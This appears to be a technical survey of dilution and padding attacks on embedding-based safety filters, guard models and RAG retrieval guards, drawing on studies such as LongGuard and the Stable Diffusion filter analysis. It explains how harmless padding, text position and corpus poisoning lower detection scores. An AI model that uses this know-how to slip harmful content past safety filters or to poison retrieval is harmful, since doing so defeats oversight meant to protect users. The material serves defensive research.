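# Dilution and padding attacks on embedding-based safety filters and retrieval guards

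## What is an embedding-based filter, and what does it mean to dilute its input?

An embedding-based filter is a safety check that turns a text or an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and uses those numbers to decide whether to let the content through. Developers use these filters to screen chatbot inputs, image generator outputs, and the document collections and memories that AI systems draw on. The filters are fast, need little compute, and can catch a paraphrase that a list of forbidden words would miss. But one embedding usually represents the whole input. If most of the input is harmless, the embedding mostly reflects the harmless content, and the harmful part may not change it enough for the filter to block the input.

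Dilution is the fall in a detector's score when harmful content becomes a smaller share of the text it examines. Padding is the harmless text added to the input, whether or not it lowers the score. Corpus poisoning is a related problem that also involves embeddings. An attacker plants passages in a document collection so that a system retrieves them and they influence its answers.

### From tokens to one vector

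Language models process text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. An embedding model turns a sequence of tokens into a vector, a list of numbers with a fixed length. Training places the vectors of texts with similar meanings close together, which *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes as the purpose of such models. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 returns 3,072 numbers by default, whether the input is a three-word question or a long document. It also places images, audio and video in the same space, so a program can compare a picture with a phrase.

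The step that turns many tokens into one vector matters most for dilution. In the model that *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes, a neural network first computes one vector per token, taking the surrounding tokens into account. The model then averages these vectors, and a linear step brings the average to its final size. The rule that combines many vectors or scores into one is called pooling, and averaging is called mean-pooling.

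*Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes a model that appends an end marker to the text and uses the vector at that position instead of averaging over tokens. Schechter Vera and colleagues compared mean-pooling with taking the first token's vector, taking the last token's, and a learned weighting, and the plain average scored highest overall on a broad multilingual benchmark. In *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026), a food-delivery search team got the opposite result. Averaging put a correct result first in 2.1% of test searches, against 18.1% for the end-marker vector. The team's explanation is that averaging "dilutes salient fields with boilerplate and separators", which is dilution without an attacker. However, the underlying model's training also favoured the end marker, so the gap does not measure the effect of averaging alone.

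To compare two vectors, most systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives 24 divided by 25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Doubling every number in a vector doesn't change the result, which depends only on direction. A filter that uses this measure also needs a threshold, the score at which it starts to flag inputs.

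Embedding models also limit the length of their input. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) tested four models at NVIDIA, of which two accept up to 512 tokens, one 4,096 and one 8,192. A longer text must be cut off at the limit or split into chunks, each with its own embedding or score. Splitting requires another pooling step to turn the chunk scores into one decision. Max-pooling keeps the highest score, so a single bad chunk is enough to flag the text.

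### An early filter, step by step

The clearest documented example is an old one, the safety filter that Stability AI included when it released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022. The filter's code was open, but its design was undocumented. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the code of version 1.4 to work out what the filter did.

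The user types a prompt and the model generates an image. Before the user sees it, CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds pictures and captions in a shared space, converts the image to a vector of 768 numbers. The filter computes the cosine similarity between that vector and 17 fixed vectors, each the embedding of a short phrase for a sensitive concept. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any similarity exceeds its concept's threshold, the filter discards the image and the user gets a black picture. Three more vectors represent "special care" concepts, all depictions of children. If the image is close to any of these, the filter lowers the thresholds for the other 17 concepts, which makes it stricter.

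Thresholds around 0.2 only have meaning relative to the scores that other pictures and phrases get in the same model, even though they look low on a scale that ends at 1. The filter takes the maximum over concepts, so an image close to one concept can be flagged even if it is far from the other 16. It computes one vector for the whole image rather than taking a maximum over its parts, so the rest of the image can dilute the effect of an unsafe part.

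This filter also failed in two ways unrelated to dilution. All 17 of its concepts were sexual, so it let violent images through however prominent the violence was. It also blocked some harmless images because they lay close to those concepts in the embedding space. It blocked 8 of 15 pictures of one politician jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers put other people in the same scene.

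Filters still use this basic design. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audits text filters for image generators, including Latent Guard, which compares an embedding of the prompt with embeddings of harmful concepts and flags the prompt if a similarity score exceeds a set threshold. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) compares the prompt with whole sets of benign and harmful concepts instead of using one-to-one matching.

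### What counts as an error

A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose a filter scores eight messages. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four harmless ones get 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the filter flags every message that scores above 0.55, it misses one harmful message and flags no harmless ones, so the miss rate is 25% and the false-positive rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the last harmful message but also flags two harmless ones, so the miss rate falls to zero and the false-positive rate rises to 50%. A filter's operating point is the threshold used in practice, together with the two error rates it produces.

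Researchers often report AUROC instead, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. The eight messages form 16 harmful-harmless pairs, and the harmful message has the higher score in 14 of them, so AUROC is 0.875. Suppose padding lowers the third harmful message's score from 0.6 to 0.45. AUROC falls only slightly, to 13/16, or about 0.81, but the miss rate at the 0.55 threshold doubles to 50%. A good AUROC on padded text is therefore a poor guide to how many padded items a deployed filter lets through.

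False positives matter because harmless messages are much more common than harmful ones. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms for every harmful message. This is why *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents Anthropic's production safeguards, compares systems with each set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. Default settings in released products can produce far more false positives. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documents a check based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. At its default threshold, the check catches 31.19% of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and has a false-positive rate of 7.44%.

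A filter's error rate also depends on the data used to test it. Galinkin and Sablotny ran one of their detectors on two public collections of prompts. It missed 4.35% of the jailbreaks in one and 81.32% in the other, with a false positive rate below 0.5% on both. Any error rate for padded text likewise depends on which harmful items were tested and where the threshold was set.

### Where the checks sit

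The most common checks are on the user's prompt before it reaches the model and on the model's answer before it reaches the user, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its open guardrail library. The library can also check retrieved documents and the inputs and results of tool calls.

Retrieved documents come in through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using passages from a document collection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The system cuts source documents into chunks and embeds them in advance. When a query arrives, a retriever finds candidate chunks, typically by embedding similarity, and a reranker evaluates each candidate together with the query and reorders the list. The remaining chunks go into the model's prompt. A retrieval guard is a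 check in this process that removes suspicious passages or reduces their weight before they reach the model.

AI agents act through software tools and also receive text from them. In an experiment in *RAISED* (2026), Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 86 million parameters, scores every new tool response, and the system replaces each flagged response with a short notice. Because the system flags whole responses, if one planted sentence gets a response flagged, the agent loses the rest of the text too.

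Agents may also keep a long-term memory and recall entries from it by their similarity to the current task. Memory screening can happen when the agent stores an entry or when it recalls one. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) screens entries when the agent stores them. *Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent send recalled plans for inspection, along with the new plan it has made from them.

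### Similarity filters, classifiers, probes and judges

People use "filter" and "guardrail" for quite different mechanisms. The Stable Diffusion check is a similarity filter, which compares an embedding with stored reference vectors. For text, the references are often known attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to embed a collection of known adversarial prompts, embed each incoming prompt with the same model, and flag close matches. Spider-Sense does this too, but while a high similarity settles the case at once, a low one sends the content to a language model for closer analysis. An attacker who lowers the score by dilution therefore triggers a slower examination instead of passing automatically, provided the agent sent the content for checking in the first place.

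A classifier on embeddings learns from labelled examples which regions of the embedding space are harmful, and uses no list of references at inspection time. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) feeds a vector of 384 numbers to a small classifier that returns a probability of harm, and blocks the prompt if that probability is 0.25 or above. The system caught 95.9% of harmful prompts and took 37.6 milliseconds per request, compared with 255 milliseconds for a guard built on a full language model. However, one family of disguised prompts scored so low that catching it required a threshold of 0.03.

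Learning a decision boundary is not clearly better than looking up the nearest known prompt. Using the same embedding model for both methods, Galinkin and Sablotny found that lookup missed 11.96% of jailbreaks at 3.13% false positives, while a neural network missed 13.13% at 2.36%. Both methods start from the same vector, so neither can recover information lost in the embedding. According to its model card, the detector that NVIDIA released from this work takes as input a vector of about 768 numbers from a named embedding model and never receives the text itself.

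An activation probe is also a small classifier, but its input is the internal vectors of a language model, usually the one it protects. Since that model computes those vectors anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public Gemini service. The paper's simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Another design keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned components, which the paper says is meant to prevent "dilution" when harmful content occupies a small part of a long input.

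A language model used as a judge receives the text with instructions and answers in words, and a program extracts the verdict from that answer. In the Gemini work, the judge outputs a decision directly, with no score to set a threshold on. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) is a mixed form. It runs a guard language model only partway and applies a linear classifier to its internal vector, so it is a probe on a model that would otherwise serve as a judge.

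Because of these differences, a result for one type of filter may not hold for another. Padding that defeats a mean-pooled embedding may not defeat a probe that keeps the highest token score. A judge has no single pooled vector to dilute, but it can still miss one bad sentence in a long document for other reasons. Constitutional Classifiers++ found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, which is direct evidence that the types fail on different inputs.

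### Low scores for evasion, high scores for poisoning

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines evasion as changing an input at deployment so that a trained model gets it wrong. Padding a harmful text to get it past a filter fits that definition. The attacker needs the padded text to score low, either on similarity to a list of bad content or on a classifier trained to recognize such content.

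Poisoning in NIST's sense happens during training, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model. In corpus poisoning, the attacker leaves training alone and inserts passages into a collection that the system searches later. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) and *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) both describe the same aim for attacks on retrievers that rank by embedding similarity: the planted passages should be highly similar to particular queries, so that the retriever returns them. Here the attacker needs a high similarity score against users' queries. Memory poisoning works the same way, so Gowda's detector flags new entries that lie unusually close to recent queries.

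Filler that moves a passage away from known bad content may also move it away from the query, and then the retriever won't return it. An attacker who plants a harmful passage behind a retrieval guard therefore needs it to be highly similar to the query and still score low on the guard.

Success also means different things for different attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system produces the outcome the attacker wanted. For a planted passage, Gowda separately measures how often the poisoned entry is retrieved for the targeted queries and how often the agent then acts on it. If an entry is always retrieved and the agent acts on it half the time, the attack succeeds in half of all attempts. A padded prompt must pass the filter and then get a harmful answer from the model, and a miss rate measures only the first step. It also matters whether the test used an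 adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, because a filter that stops ordinary padding may still fail against an attacker who knows how it pools its scores.

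## Why can harmless text lower a similarity score?

The effect is easiest to see in a mean-pooled embedding, because its vector is an average. Take a text in which a share f of the tokens is harmful. Call the average vector of the harmful tokens h and the average vector of the harmless ones b. The vector of the whole text is then

$$v = fh + (1-f)b$$

A filter compares v with a reference vector p, the embedding of some known bad content. If h, b and p all have length 1, the cosine similarity is

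$$\cos(v,p) = \frac{f\cos(h,p) + (1-f)\cos(b,p)}{\sqrt{f^2 + (1-f)^2 + 2f(1-f)\cos(h,b)}}$$

The numerator is a weighted average of the scores that the harmful and harmless parts would get on their own. The denominator is the length of v, which is less than 1 whenever h and b point in different directions, because they partly cancel out.

Suppose the harmful part has a similarity of 0.8 to the reference, the harmless part has 0.1, and the two parts have a similarity of 0.1 to each other. These numbers are only an illustration and describe no real product. When half the text is harmful, the top is 0.45 and the bottom is about 0.74, so the similarity is about 0.61. Other shares give the following results:

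| Harmful share f | Weighted average (top) | Length of v (bottom) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

### How far the score can fall

If both parts have a positive similarity to the reference, adding more harmless text brings the score closer to 0.1, the harmless text's own score, but never below it. Dilution can only defeat a filter whose threshold is higher than that score. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 catches the text that is half harmful but misses the one that is a quarter harmful. A threshold of 0.15 would catch even the text that is one-tenth harmful. But real harmless texts don't all score 0.1, and any that scored above 0.15 would be false positives.

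The score of ordinary text also depends on the embedding model. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the average distance between sentence embeddings in two corpora for three widely used models. The distances correspond to average cosine similarities of about 0.2 for all-mpnet, 0.4 for bge-large and 0.8 for e5-large. With e5-large, two arbitrary sentences are about as similar as the harmful text and its reference in the example above, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag nearly everything. A high baseline doesn't make a model bad, since all three perform about equally well on practical tasks.

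The cosine also falls more slowly than the harmful share, because the formula divides by the length of v. A text that is three-quarters harmful still scores 0.77, and one that is half harmful keeps about three-quarters of the original score. Comparing the score with the harmful share is misleading when that share is low. The text that is one-tenth harmful keeps 23% of the original score, but the harmless text contributes more than half of the weighted average behind that score (0.09 of 0.17).

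### Mixed texts and long texts

Most texts contain more than two kinds of content. For a text of k sentences, Gao and colleagues proved an exact relation between how much the sentences differ from one another and how far their average lies from them. Let C<sub>pair</sub> be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between pairs of sentences, and C<sub>mean</sub> the average distance between a sentence and the pooled vector. If every sentence vector has length 1 and equal weight,

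$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}$$

If ten sentences cover related subjects and the average distance between pairs is 0.3, the average similarity between a sentence and the pooled vector is 0.85. If the ten sentences are unrelated and the average distance is 1, the average similarity is 0.32. An individual sentence can have a much lower similarity than the average.

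Real encoders process the whole text at once instead of averaging separate sentence vectors. To test whether the relation still holds, Gao and colleagues joined ten sentences at a time from a corpus of scientific abstracts, embedded each group as one text with bge-large, and repeated this 600 times with more and less varied groups. The rank correlation between the variety of the sentences and their distance from the text's vector was 0.88, so the encoder closely follows the predicted order. However, a rank correlation does not show whether the formula gives the right values.

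Length itself may also have an effect. *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) reports that the embeddings of longer texts collapse into a narrow space, so short and long texts have differently distributed vectors. The proposed cause is attention, which lets each token's vector take in information from the other tokens. According to Gao and colleagues' summary of that work, attention smooths out more of the variation in meaning as the input grows.

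Gao and colleagues tested whether length or mixed content matters more. They lengthened each sentence by repeating it, by adding the sentences that followed it, or by adding random sentences from the corpus. When they made sentences from the scientific abstracts ten times longer, adding random sentences drew the embeddings together about three times as much as repetition did. Repetition almost never changed a sentence's nearest neighbour in a search. Adding sentences, whether consecutive or random, left it unchanged in about 70% of searches at first and in fewer as the texts grew. Mixed content therefore seems to matter more than length. The distinction is less useful in practice, because long texts usually cover several subjects and rarely repeat one sentence.

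This crowding also makes it harder for a filter to separate harmful texts from harmless ones with a threshold. If the vectors of long, mixed texts are close together, so are their similarities to a fixed reference. The same threshold may also produce different error rates on short and long inputs.

### Where real encoders depart from the average

The averaging model is a reasonable approximation for many encoders. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) embedded whole documents and their individual sentences, then fitted each document's vector as a weighted sum of its sentence vectors. The weighted sums accounted for 87.6% of the variance on average, and between 75% and 99% depending on the model and dataset. However, the researchers fitted the weights separately for each document, and such a fit improves with every extra sentence. The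 result shows that a document's vector is close to some combination of its sentence vectors, but not that each sentence counts in proportion to its length.

One reason for the remaining difference is that tokens influence one another before the encoder averages their vectors. In the toy example, the harmful tokens contribute the same vector h whatever surrounds them, but in a real encoder, attention mixes some of the surrounding text into their vectors. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, found that the token vectors within a text usually lie closer together in models trained to produce embeddings than in the general language models they come from. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much averaging hides the differences between the token vectors of two Wikipedia texts. The language model BERT scored 0.396, and GTE-base, an embedding model built from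 it, scored 0.018. Seven of the eight embedding models scored lower than the models they were built from, and one scored higher.

That finding explains why a method as crude as averaging works on ordinary text, but it may make dilution harder to undo. If the vectors for harmful tokens already reflect some of the surrounding text, examining token vectors individually will not fully recover the original content. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*. They joined several Wikipedia articles into one document, embedded it with the mean-pooling model jina-v3, and averaged each article's token vectors. They then compared each average with the article's standalone embedding. The two were close for articles at the start of the document and further apart for later ones.

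Other models take the embedding from a single token, such as the end marker in Qwen3 Embedding. The averaging formula still roughly applies if attention weights replace the share of tokens. But a harmful passage that makes up a tenth of the text may receive much more or much less than a tenth of the attention, so its share of the text alone does not determine the score.

If a system truncates a text at the model's input limit, the text past the limit has no effect on the vector, so a low score is no evidence about that text.

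### Does position matter?

In a plain average, the order of the sentences makes no difference. Lee and colleagues tested whether this is true of real encoders, using 1,000 documents that included scientific papers, essays and product reviews. They added meaningless placeholder text, equal to between 5% and 100% of the document's length, at the beginning, middle or end, and measured the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the original. Text at the beginning lowered the similarity by up to 8.5% more than text in the middle and up to 12.3% more than text at the end. Lee and colleagues report testing eight models but name only seven.

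The effect varied with how a model encodes the order of its tokens. When the added text was a fifth of the content, models with rotary encoding, a common method in recent language models, had an average similarity of 0.819 if the text was added at the beginning and 0.968 if it was added at the end. For models with another method, ALiBi, the figures were 0.981 and 0.999. Removing text had a similar but weaker effect. When the researchers removed half the sentences from the middle of a document, the median similarity to the original was still 95%.

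Two differences limit how far these results apply to filters. Lee and colleagues compared each altered document with its original, whereas a filter compares the text with a reference vector, so a 12% difference in their test does not mean a 12% difference in a filter's score. They also truncated long documents from the end, so text added at the end of a document that already filled the model's window was cut off and had no effect, which may explain part of the gap.

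Lee and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of each document, to rule out the explanation that people put important sentences first. Earlier sentences still received more weight, but the correlation between position and weight was only between −0.08 and −0.13, so position explains less than 2% of the variation in the weight of individual sentences.

Schuhmacher and colleagues found much larger differences in long documents. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens each, tried the articles in every order, and compared the document's embedding with that of each article on its own. An equally weighted average of three unrelated articles would have a similarity of about 0.58 to each. With mGTE, which takes its embedding from a marker at the start of the text, German documents of three articles had a similarity of 0.94 to the first article and 0.43 to each of the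 others. English documents showed a much smaller drop, from 0.75 for the first article to 0.64 for the third. The mean-pooling model jina-v3 also favoured the first article in both languages, so averaging the tokens does not remove the bias.

In documents that mixed languages, English articles were well represented regardless of position, as were Chinese articles in mGTE. How much a passage contributes to an embedding therefore depends on its language and position as well as its length.

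### Where the bias comes from and whether it can be corrected

The bias toward the beginning of a text appears to come mainly from training. In *Dwell in the Beginning*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024) followed one model through its training stages, comparing each document's embedding with the embeddings of ten equal pieces of it. They found no noticeable preference for the beginning after ordinary language-model training. The preference appeared once the model learned to give related texts similar embeddings, with both average pooling and single-token pooling.

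Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, showed that training data can change which position a retriever favours. They trained three versions of each of eight models on documents with the relevant passage always at the beginning, always in the middle or always at the end, and a fourth version on an even mixture. All eight models came to favour the position where the relevant passage had appeared in training. The even mixture reduced the relative gap between the best and worst positions by 56–87% compared with the most biased version. Changing the pooling rule in one of the models, including to max-pooling over tokens, did not change which position it favoured.

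Yu and colleagues tested two of the models by moving the relevant passage through ten positions in a document while keeping the rest of the text the same. The similarity to the query changed by about 0.01 to 0.03 in the versions with one-sided training, and by less than 0.006 in the evenly trained ones. A shift of that size can reorder search results, where many documents have nearly equal scores. In a filter with a fixed threshold, it would affect only texts already close to the threshold.

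*PosIR* (2026), a multilingual search benchmark, found position bias across ten leading embedding models, and the bias grew with document length. Most models favoured the beginning of a document, but some favoured the end, so no single correction would suit all of them. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found that rerankers and keyword search were less sensitive to position than embedding models.

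In mGTE, the start marker gave more attention to the first 128 tokens of content than to any later block of that size. Schuhmacher and colleagues proposed a correction, attention calibration, that needs no retraining. It divides the text into blocks and gives each block the same total attention, while keeping the relative weights of the tokens within it. This reduced the first article's influence on the document's embedding and increased that of the later articles.

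Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues were the first to test this method on search, in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (June 2026). They found that full equalization could make search worse overall, because the losses for early passages outweighed the gains for later ones. A setting halfway between the original and the equalized attention worked better. For one Qwen3 embedding model, the halfway setting lowered search quality from 88.5 to 83.5 out of 100 when the answer was in the first third of a passage, but raised it from 65.6 to 75.6 when the answer was in the last third. On the PosIR benchmark, calibration reduced the relative gap between positions by up to 43%.

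Evening out the positions does not prevent dilution, however. Michail and colleagues also split each passage into chunks, embedded them separately and averaged the results, much like the toy model at the start of this section. For the model bge-m3, this nearly removed the difference between the beginning and the end, but mostly by lowering the score for the beginning from 88.8 to 73.7. The score for the end rose only from 71.9 to 72.8. Averaging treated the chunks more equally, but it still combined them all into a single vector.

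## What happens to detection when harmful text is a small part of the input?

Most published experiments on this question tested detectors that don't compare embeddings. These were spam filters, general language models, small classifiers, and guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Most of them caught less harmful text when harmless text surrounded it, with losses ranging from a few percentage points to almost all detections.

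### Spam filters that add up words

The dilution problem arose first in spam filtering. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) recounts that in 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, an early advocate of statistical spam filters, argued that spammers would have to "dilute their emails with especially innocent words". Graham thought this was impractical because the most innocent words differ from one recipient to the next.

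Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested the idea on two types of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. They trained one filter of each type for all users, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, so Graham's objection applied less. Both types give each word a weight, positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights in a message and blocks it if the total exceeds a threshold. Naive Bayes sets each weight from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, while maximum entropy fits all the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail.

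Even neutral text can lower the score of an averaged embedding, because it reduces the harmful text's share of the average. When a filter sums word weights instead, words with a weight of zero don't change the score, so a spammer must add words with negative weights to lower it.

Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. They first considered blind additions, which a spammer chooses without feedback from the filter. Random dictionary words failed completely and made messages look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Common English words worked only in large numbers, roughly 850 to 2,100. The best lists of words typical of legitimate mail and rare in spam needed only 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Blind additions therefore failed against naive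 Bayes only when the spammer chose the words badly. Graham-Cumming's review draws the same distinction, and in his own earlier test only 0.04% of spam padded with random words got through.

A spammer who could see the filter's decisions needed far fewer words, 29 for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy, but finding them took more than 60,000 test messages. Maximum entropy was more accurate on ordinary mail but easier to defeat with feedback, so accuracy on unpadded messages was a poor guide to how well a filter withstood padding.

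Retraining was the remedy that worked. Before retraining, padding blocked spam with words found using feedback from the filters got between 63% and nearly 100% of it through. After retraining on padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had originally. However, the test used the same kind of padding as the training, and a spammer could look for new words. A later defence instead scored the parts of each message separately.

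*All You Need is "Love"* (2018) explains why a falling hate speech score is misleading. Adding hateful material to an ordinary text makes it hateful, but adding ordinary material to a hateful text does not necessarily make it harmless. For example, a long, friendly letter that ends with a threat is still threatening. A detector that weighs good words against bad ones misses this difference because it lets either kind offset the other.

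### Finding the harmful sentences in a list

Language models might cope better than a sum of word weights because they take word order and context into account. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They drew harmful and harmless sentences at random from one of three datasets, covering hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. They numbered the sentences and asked the model to list the harmful ones, with 128 trials per setting. Each model had to locate the harmful sentences rather than give one verdict on the whole text, and none was an embedding filter.

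To isolate the effect of dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser fixed the number of harmful sentences in a list, at between 10 and 100, and added harmless ones to make lists of up to 200 sentences. As the list grew, Llama 3's recall (the share of harmful sentences it caught) and precision (the share of flagged sentences that were harmful) both fell. Recall also fell for Qwen and Mistral, but their precision stayed about the same.

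The drop in recall is better evidence of dilution than a drop in precision. Precision tends to fall as harmless sentences accumulate, even if the detector treats every sentence as before, because there are more chances for a false positive. The researchers' tests on single sentences show how large this effect can be. Llama 3 judged the toxic-comment dataset, in which 10.8% of sentences are toxic, one sentence at a time. Its recall was 98.4%, but its precision was only 28.4%. On a version with equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences, precision was 76.4%. The published figures imply that Llama 3 flagged about 30% of the harmless sentences in both versions. At that rate, a filter that blocked every text with a flagged sentence would block most long harmless texts.

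Giving the models many sentences at once reduced this overreaction. They flagged roughly the right number of sentences, but often the wrong ones. In a separate test with inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens, Llama 3's overall performance on harmful and harmless sentences was best when about a quarter of the input was harmful. When half was harmful, it caught more of the harmful sentences but also flagged more of the harmless ones.

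The models also generally caught harmful sentences most often at the beginning of the list and least often at the end, a bias similar to that of many embedding models. Mistral did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning on two of the three datasets. All three models detected explicit harm more often than implied harm. Even with single sentences, Qwen caught 87% of the explicitly offensive ones and 59% of the implicitly offensive ones.

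These results are hard to translate into a filter's miss rate. A filter that blocks a text after flagging a single sentence can miss nine out of ten harmful sentences and still make the right decision. But the most diluted lists were still 5% harmful, and an attacker could make that share much smaller. The lists also had no connecting topic, unlike real documents.

### Guard models on inputs of up to 32,000 words

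The most direct test of dilution in purpose-built safety models comes from Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*. They tested 13 open guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. They placed a short harmful or harmless text among Wikipedia passages, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words, and the guard had to give one verdict on the whole. With the strict settings, average recall on harmful texts fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest. The models differed widely:

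| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Harmless texts flagged, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 1.4% |
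| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 43.1% |

The two guards that held up best also flagged at least a fifth of the harmless texts, so part of their advantage may come from being stricter overall. Some of WildGuard's errors were formatting failures. At the longest length, about 40% of its outputs were not in the required format, and Chen and colleagues counted each as an error. A system that blocked the input whenever the guard gave no valid verdict would miss fewer harmful texts but block many harmless ones.

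Longer inputs also have a smaller harmful share, so the researchers ran a control in which they repeated each harmful text until it filled the whole input. Recall fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a loss of 18 percentage points, compared with 51 when the harmful text was diluted. Most of the decline therefore comes from dilution rather than length. The control isn't perfect, because repetition also gives the guard many chances to detect the same harmful text. Surrounding the harmful text with conversation, source code or Chinese also lowered recall, with average losses of 33 to 41 points across six guards.

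A guard model has no pooled vector, but its attention can dilute harmful text much as averaging does in the simplest of the Gemini probes. The guard bases its verdict on the last token of the input. In six guards, that token's attention to the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest inputs. Length increased far more, by a factor of 128, so the guards did pick out harmful text to some extent, but not enough. When Chen and colleagues hid everything except the harmful text, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping an equally short piece of the harmless text instead lowered recall to 24.0%, so a shorter input alone does not explain the improvement.

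### Harmless documents push verdicts towards "safe"

A guard in a RAG system may receive retrieved documents along with the user's query. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests how harmless documents affect the guard's verdict. Three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose GPT-oss models judged 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across models. On average, 72% of these changes were from correct to wrong. When the models judged answers instead of queries, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

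The documents had a similar effect on harmless queries, changing about 14% of the verdicts, but two-thirds of those changes corrected a false positive. She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate encyclopedic text with safe content. In the LongGuard experiment, nine of the 13 guards also flagged fewer harmless texts as the inputs grew. The other four were the ones with frequent formatting failures.

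Published results suggest that lowering the threshold for long inputs would not fully restore detection for every guard. It would if padding lowered harmful and harmless scores equally. Between the shortest and longest inputs in LongGuard, Llama Guard 3's recall fell by 52 points, while its false-positive rate fell by 6.

The two studies disagree about how much the amount of harmless text matters. In LongGuard, recall kept falling as the text grew. She et al. found that one document caused most of the changes and that going up to ten added little for most guards. They also found that random documents had roughly the same effect as relevant ones. One possible reason for the disagreement is that She et al. used a standard RAG template, which may make the query easy to find, whereas in LongGuard, Chen et al. placed the harmful text among the passages. The inputs in She et al. were also much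 shorter than the longest ones in LongGuard.

Simple fixes had little effect. Telling the models to ignore the retrieved documents reduced the number of changed verdicts on queries for three of the five models, but for four of the five it raised the share of changes for the worse. Having the larger GPT-oss model reason more before its verdict reduced the changes by about 0.5 points for queries and 1.5 points for answers. In LongGuard, two guards built to reason before answering still lost 44 and 63 points of recall.

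### Detectors that held up

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B lost only 15 points of recall in LongGuard, and the two GPT-oss models were the most robust of the five when they judged queries. But the smaller one was the least robust when it judged answers, changing 15% of its verdicts, so a guard that withstands added harmless text when judging queries may not withstand it when judging answers.

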